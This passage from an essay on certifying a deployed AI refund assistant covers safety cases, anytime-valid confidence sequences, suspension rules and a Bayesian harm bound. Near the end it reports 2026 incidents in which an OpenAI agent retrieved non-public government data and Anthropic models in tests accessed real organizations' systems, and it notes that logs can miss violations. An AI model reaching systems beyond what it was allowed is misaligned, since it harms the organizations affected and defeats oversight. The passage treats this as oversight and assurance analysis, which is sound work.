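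Feakins and colleagues also criticize Clymer and colleagues for concentrating on the deployment window. They argue that engineers trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it passed its final tests. A safety case written just before release can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. They want developers to start the case with the design and maintain it until the system is retired. This is compatible with a deployment window, because a certifier needs a period to state a risk but can support that statement with evidence from the whole development process.

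Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes software in which each test or proof would produce a machine-readable record of the property, the result, the evidence and the conditions. Fixed rules would combine these records into a safety case that changes as the system does. This would help a shop notice that its completion tests used an older wrapper. But the software can only apply the rules that people give it. In one of Zhao's examples, a system that combines two models gets the lower of their robustness scores, which would be too optimistic if the combination created a new weakness.

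### Whether an argument can support eventual success

Suppose the shop drops its deadline and promises that every case eventually closes correctly, but has no proof of this. Its tests still provide some support, because a case that closes for good within 50 calls has also closed eventually. If at least 90% close by the deadline, at least 90% close eventually. But the shop gains nothing by leaving out the deadline, since "90% within ten minutes" is a stronger promise than "90% eventually".

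The argument fails for the cases that are still open. To cover them, the certifier needs a claim such as "every open case keeps some minimum chance of closing". One defeater is that some of these cases are impossible to close. The shop can investigate and rule out the causes it knows about, but waiting longer can't settle the rest. The certifier would have to accept the doubt as a remaining risk, which would leave the promise to close every case without support.

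Both worked cases also contain judgements, but the shop would have reason to revise them if an unverified refund went out or the assistant closed only 80% of cases in its first month. No such observation could disprove a judgement that every open case will eventually close, because a case that is still open could close later.

The shop could instead promise that staff will take over every case the assistant leaves open and settle it within 30 days. A certifier could support this promise with records of how quickly staff have settled such cases before, and a single case still open after 30 days would break the promise.

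## Keeping a certificate valid after deployment

The example certificate expires after 1,000 sessions or 30 days, or as soon as the shop changes the model, its instructions, the wrapper or the tools. The shop doesn't always have to start again to renew it, because some changes make test results useless but leave a proof valid.

### Which evidence survives a change

| Change | Proof that the wrapper blocks unverified refunds | Measured rate of bad states that the wrapper doesn't block | Measured completion rate |
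|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Still holds | Measure again | Measure again |
| New tool | Holds if the tool can't pay out money | Measure again | Measure again |
| Notes kept between sessions | Holds if the wrapper ignores the notes when it sets its flag | Measure again, using series of linked sessions | Measure again |
| Different customers | Still holds | Measure again | Measure again |
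| More sessions | Still holds | Supports only a weaker promise | Still holds for each case |
| New wrapper | Prove again | Measure again | Measure again |

If the model changes, the proof still holds because it covers every possible output, but the test records are no longer valid because the old sessions put no limit on how differently the new version behaves. At the speed of Nubank's simulations, repeating 58,400 safety sessions would take about four days, and 1,000 completion sessions less than two hours. A shop that rents its model should get the provider to agree to give notice before changing the version, since the certificate could otherwise lapse without the shop knowing.

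If the mix of customers is the only thing that changes and the shop has tested each customer type separately, it can recalculate the rates instead of measuring them again. It can also recalculate for a longer horizon, but the guarantee may be much weaker. A clean record that supports a 5% limit on risk over 1,000 sessions supports only a 40% limit over 10,000.

Conditions can also change without any action by the shop. Bensalem and colleagues use the term *operational design domain* for the set of conditions in which a system is certified to act, and argue that once the system leaves this domain, every later guarantee is void. The shop could define its domain by language, country and order value, and have the wrapper pass all other cases to staff. This protects the safety promise but lowers the completion rate, because handovers don't count as closed cases. Bensalem and colleagues leave open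 how a guarantee could weaken gradually as conditions drift.

### Why repeated checks need a different limit

Suppose the shop uses live sessions to renew the safety certificate, recalculating the upper 95% limit on the assistant's risk after every session and renewing as soon as that limit falls to the allowed risk. If the assistant's real risk exactly equals the allowed risk, a single test of 58,400 sessions would pass it 5% of the time. Checking after every session for up to 205,000 sessions raises the chance of passing to about 13%. If the shop keeps checking indefinitely, the assistant will eventually pass with probability one.

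At every session, this repeats the problem of extending a test after a failure, because each check gives the assistant another chance to pass. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in website experiments, where companies often watch the results continuously but analyse them as if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

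A *confidence sequence* avoids the problem. It gives a new interval $C_t$ after each observation, and all the intervals together have a 95% chance of containing the true value $\theta$:

$$P(\text{for every } t \ge 1:\; \theta \in C_t) \;\ge\; 0.95$$

The shop can therefore stop whenever it likes, for any reason.

The usual way to build a confidence sequence relies on *Ville's inequality*. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1, can't go into debt, and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable. If $L_t$ is the gambler's wealth after $t$ rounds, then

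$$P(L_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ at some time } t) \;\le\; \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 5%. If a gambler who stops on reaching €20 got there more than 5% of the time, the average final wealth would be more than €1, which is impossible in such a game. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) contrasts this with Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit only at a single fixed time.

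For the refund assistant, the gambler bets that sessions will be clean. Let $u$ be the risk per session that the certificate allows, about one in 20,000. After each session, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda(u - x)$$

where $x$ is 1 after a bad state and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the real risk is $u$ or more, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. If it does reach €20, the shop can renew.

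With $\lambda = 1$, the gambler needs 58,400 clean sessions, as in the fixed test, but a single bad state wipes out nearly everything. With $\lambda = 0.5$, growth is slower and a bad state only halves the wealth:

| Bad states so far | Sessions needed if the shop fixed this row in advance | Sessions needed with half-size bets, checked after every session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58,400 | 116,800 |
| 1 | 92,500 | 143,800 |
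| 2 | 122,700 | 170,900 |
| 5 | 205,000 | 251,900 |

The extra sessions make it possible to check at any time. Howard and colleagues show that the number of extra sessions needed is usually moderate. One of their confidence sequences stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold.

### When to suspend the certificate

The shop also needs a rule for withdrawing a certificate. Suppose a larger shop certifies 10,000 sessions with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per session. If that figure is right and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or 9.5%, and the chance of at least two is 0.5%.

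| Real risk per session | At least one violation in 10,000 sessions | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the shop suspends the certificate after one violation, it will wrongly suspend a correct certificate 9.5% of the time. If it waits for two violations, it will almost never make this mistake, but an assistant ten times as risky as promised has a 74% chance of keeping its certificate. A reasonable compromise is to stop the affected action after the first violation while staff investigate, and to suspend the certificate after the second.

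The shop can check this rule after every session without raising the chance of a false alarm, because the number of violations never falls. If violations come in clusters, the chance of two or more could exceed 0.5%, but it can't exceed 5%, since the expected number is 0.1. These figures are for one period, and over twelve periods the chance of at least one wrongful suspension would be about 5.5%.

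The completion promise needs a different rule because the shop expects some failures. The gambler bets against the promised 90% rate. Each failed case doubles the gambler's wealth, and each correctly closed case multiplies it by 8/9. At a completion rate of exactly 90%, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 8/9 = 1$, so the game is fair. If the shop suspends the promise when the wealth reaches €20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever suspending a promise that it is keeping. If the completion rate is only 80% from the start, the shop suspends the promise after roughly 75 cases on average.

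But a long good period can delay the alarm. After 1,000 cases at a 95% completion rate, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need about 1,800 cases at 80% to reach €20. The shop can fix this by dividing the €1 among 30 gamblers and having one start betting each day. The game is still fair, so the 5% limit still applies to their total wealth. The gambler who starts on the day the rate drops to 80% will raise the alarm after about 150 cases.

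*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a similar rule for comparing live results with tests. The rule triggers a warning when the lower limit on the live failure rate exceeds the upper limit on the tested rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It ignores harmless changes in customers and remains valid if the live rate keeps drifting. However, someone must find out how at least some live cases really ended, which for refunds may mean paying staff to review a sample.

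With these pieces, the shop's complete rule could be:

1. Suspend the safety promise after a single bad state that the proof was supposed to rule out. The proof allows none, so one of its assumptions must be false.
2. For other bad states, stop the affected action after the first and suspend after the second within 10,000 sessions. The smaller example certificate allows only a 5% chance of any bad state in 1,000 sessions, so there the first should be enough.
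3. Suspend the completion promise when the gamblers' total wealth reaches €20.
4. Reinstate a promise only with new evidence about the repaired version.

### Failures of a new kind

These rules catch only failures that the shop has defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. As long as the system and its tasks stay the same, this chance can only fall as testers discover more kinds. The method also divides a stake among gamblers who start at different times. It gives an upper limit on this chance, which testers can check after every session.

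One experiment tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 categories. Language models had labelled the failures, and the experiment treated these labels as correct. When the method used one of these labels for every session, it needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When it used them for only some sessions and relied on a less accurate labeller for the rest, it needed only 896 of these labels but 8,943 sessions in total.

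So a shop can use the method to tell whether it is still discovering new problems quickly, but 10% per session is far above the risks in the safety certificate. Li and colleagues also point out that the limit does not account for how serious each failure is. A failure too rare to appear in any sample could still be very serious. They can adjust for differences between test tasks and real ones only if those differences are known and bounded. A model update may introduce new kinds of failure, so the shop would have to start counting again.

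### A Bayesian bound on harm

A confidence sequence bounds an average rate, but some actions are much riskier than the average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounding the risk of each action before the agent takes it. The proposed system uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory $i$ starts with a prior weight $P(i)$, which the system updates to a posterior weight as observations $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ arrive. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

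Let $i^*$ be the true theory, which nobody can identify. The argument has four steps:

1. The inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that this posterior never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$.
2. The system keeps a set $I_t^\alpha$ of plausible theories. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
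3. That combined posterior is never more than 1. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, the true theory therefore stays in the set whenever its posterior stays above the limit in step 1.
4. The highest harm probability predicted by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

Written out, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every time $t$ and every proposed action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*, Z_{1:t}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_t^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid i, Z_{1:t})$$

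Suppose a verified customer requests a refund to a new bank account. One theory has 99% of the posterior and predicts a 0.1% chance of fraud. Another has the remaining 1% and predicts a 30% chance. The weighted average is about 0.4%, so with a 1% threshold, a system that used the average would pay the refund. If $\alpha$ is below 1%, the proposed system would refuse, because the set of plausible theories would include the one that predicts a 30% chance of fraud.

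The bound holds at all times, but it limits the risk of each action rather than the total risk. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause harm about 93% of the time. To cover a month of tool calls, the shop would again need a limit of about one in a million per call.

#### The true theory must be on the list

The guarantee requires that the true theory is among those considered and has a positive prior weight. To choose $\alpha$, the designer must also know how small that weight might be. If the weight could be one in a billion, $\alpha$ must be below one in 20 billion for $\delta = 0.05$. The set might then include so many far-fetched theories that the system would reject almost everything.

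Bengio and colleagues saw this caution in a simulated game where an agent chose among ten options and lost if its reward was too high. All 1,024 possible reward rules had equal prior weight, so the condition held by design. With a small $\alpha$, the system blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely lost but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often lost.

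A forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that nobody can check this condition without already having an adequate model of the world, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that the guarantee has no fallback if the condition fails. Bengio and colleagues describe a partial one for independent observations, in which the system settles on the theories closest to the truth. But the post seems right that the harm bound would be lost, because a theory can predict ordinary sessions very well and still underestimate a rare fraud. Bengio and colleagues hope later work can use partial theories and avoid the requirement.

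While the log works correctly, a system that learns about harm from it can't tell "harm occurred" from "the log recorded harm", because both theories predict the same data. If the log then misses a harmful event, the data will favour the second theory. The system could try to prevent the log's first failure by treating tampering as harm, but it can't learn about an event that its records never contain.

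### Incidents in 2026

A serious event in 2026 was initially missing from the records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public data from an Australian government portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' runs. OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government is investigating why its systems didn't detect the breach.

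A certificate covering this agent for June would have expired with an apparently clean record six weeks before OpenAI documented the breach. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would do this. It does show that a log can look clean because nobody has found the violation yet.

The shop has a similar weakness, because the wrapper can't log a payment that bypasses it. The shop should compare the log with its bank statements before treating a month as clean.

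After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had accessed the real systems of three organizations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found these incidents in six. Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments run by another company. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access.

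That company was Irregular, which tests AI models for several developers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) adds that the company declined to say whether the issue had affected other clients.

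Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a certifier shouldn't use this as the risk per run, because the runs aren't independent. One misconfiguration can expose many of them at once. The assurances from four developers weren't independent either, because all four relied on the same supplier.

The corresponding assumption for the shop is that only the wrapper and the staff program can pay refunds. An audit before release shows only that this was true on the day of the audit. The shop could also run a small program every night that tries to make a one-cent payment by every other route, and suspend the certificate if any attempt succeeds.

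### Repeated audits

Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027. Such laws could require regular audits of AI developers. But checking whether a developer follows its own safety procedures wouldn't certify either promise for the shop's assistant, because the developer doesn't control the shop's wrapper, tools or customers.

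To certify the safety promise, an auditor would have to check the wrapper proof, the payment routes and whether the logs are complete. To certify completion by the deadline, the auditor would need a sample of the shop's own cases and a way to tell which ones the assistant closed correctly. Audits would also have to keep pace with changes to the assistant. If the provider updates the model every month, a yearly audit would test only one version in twelve.
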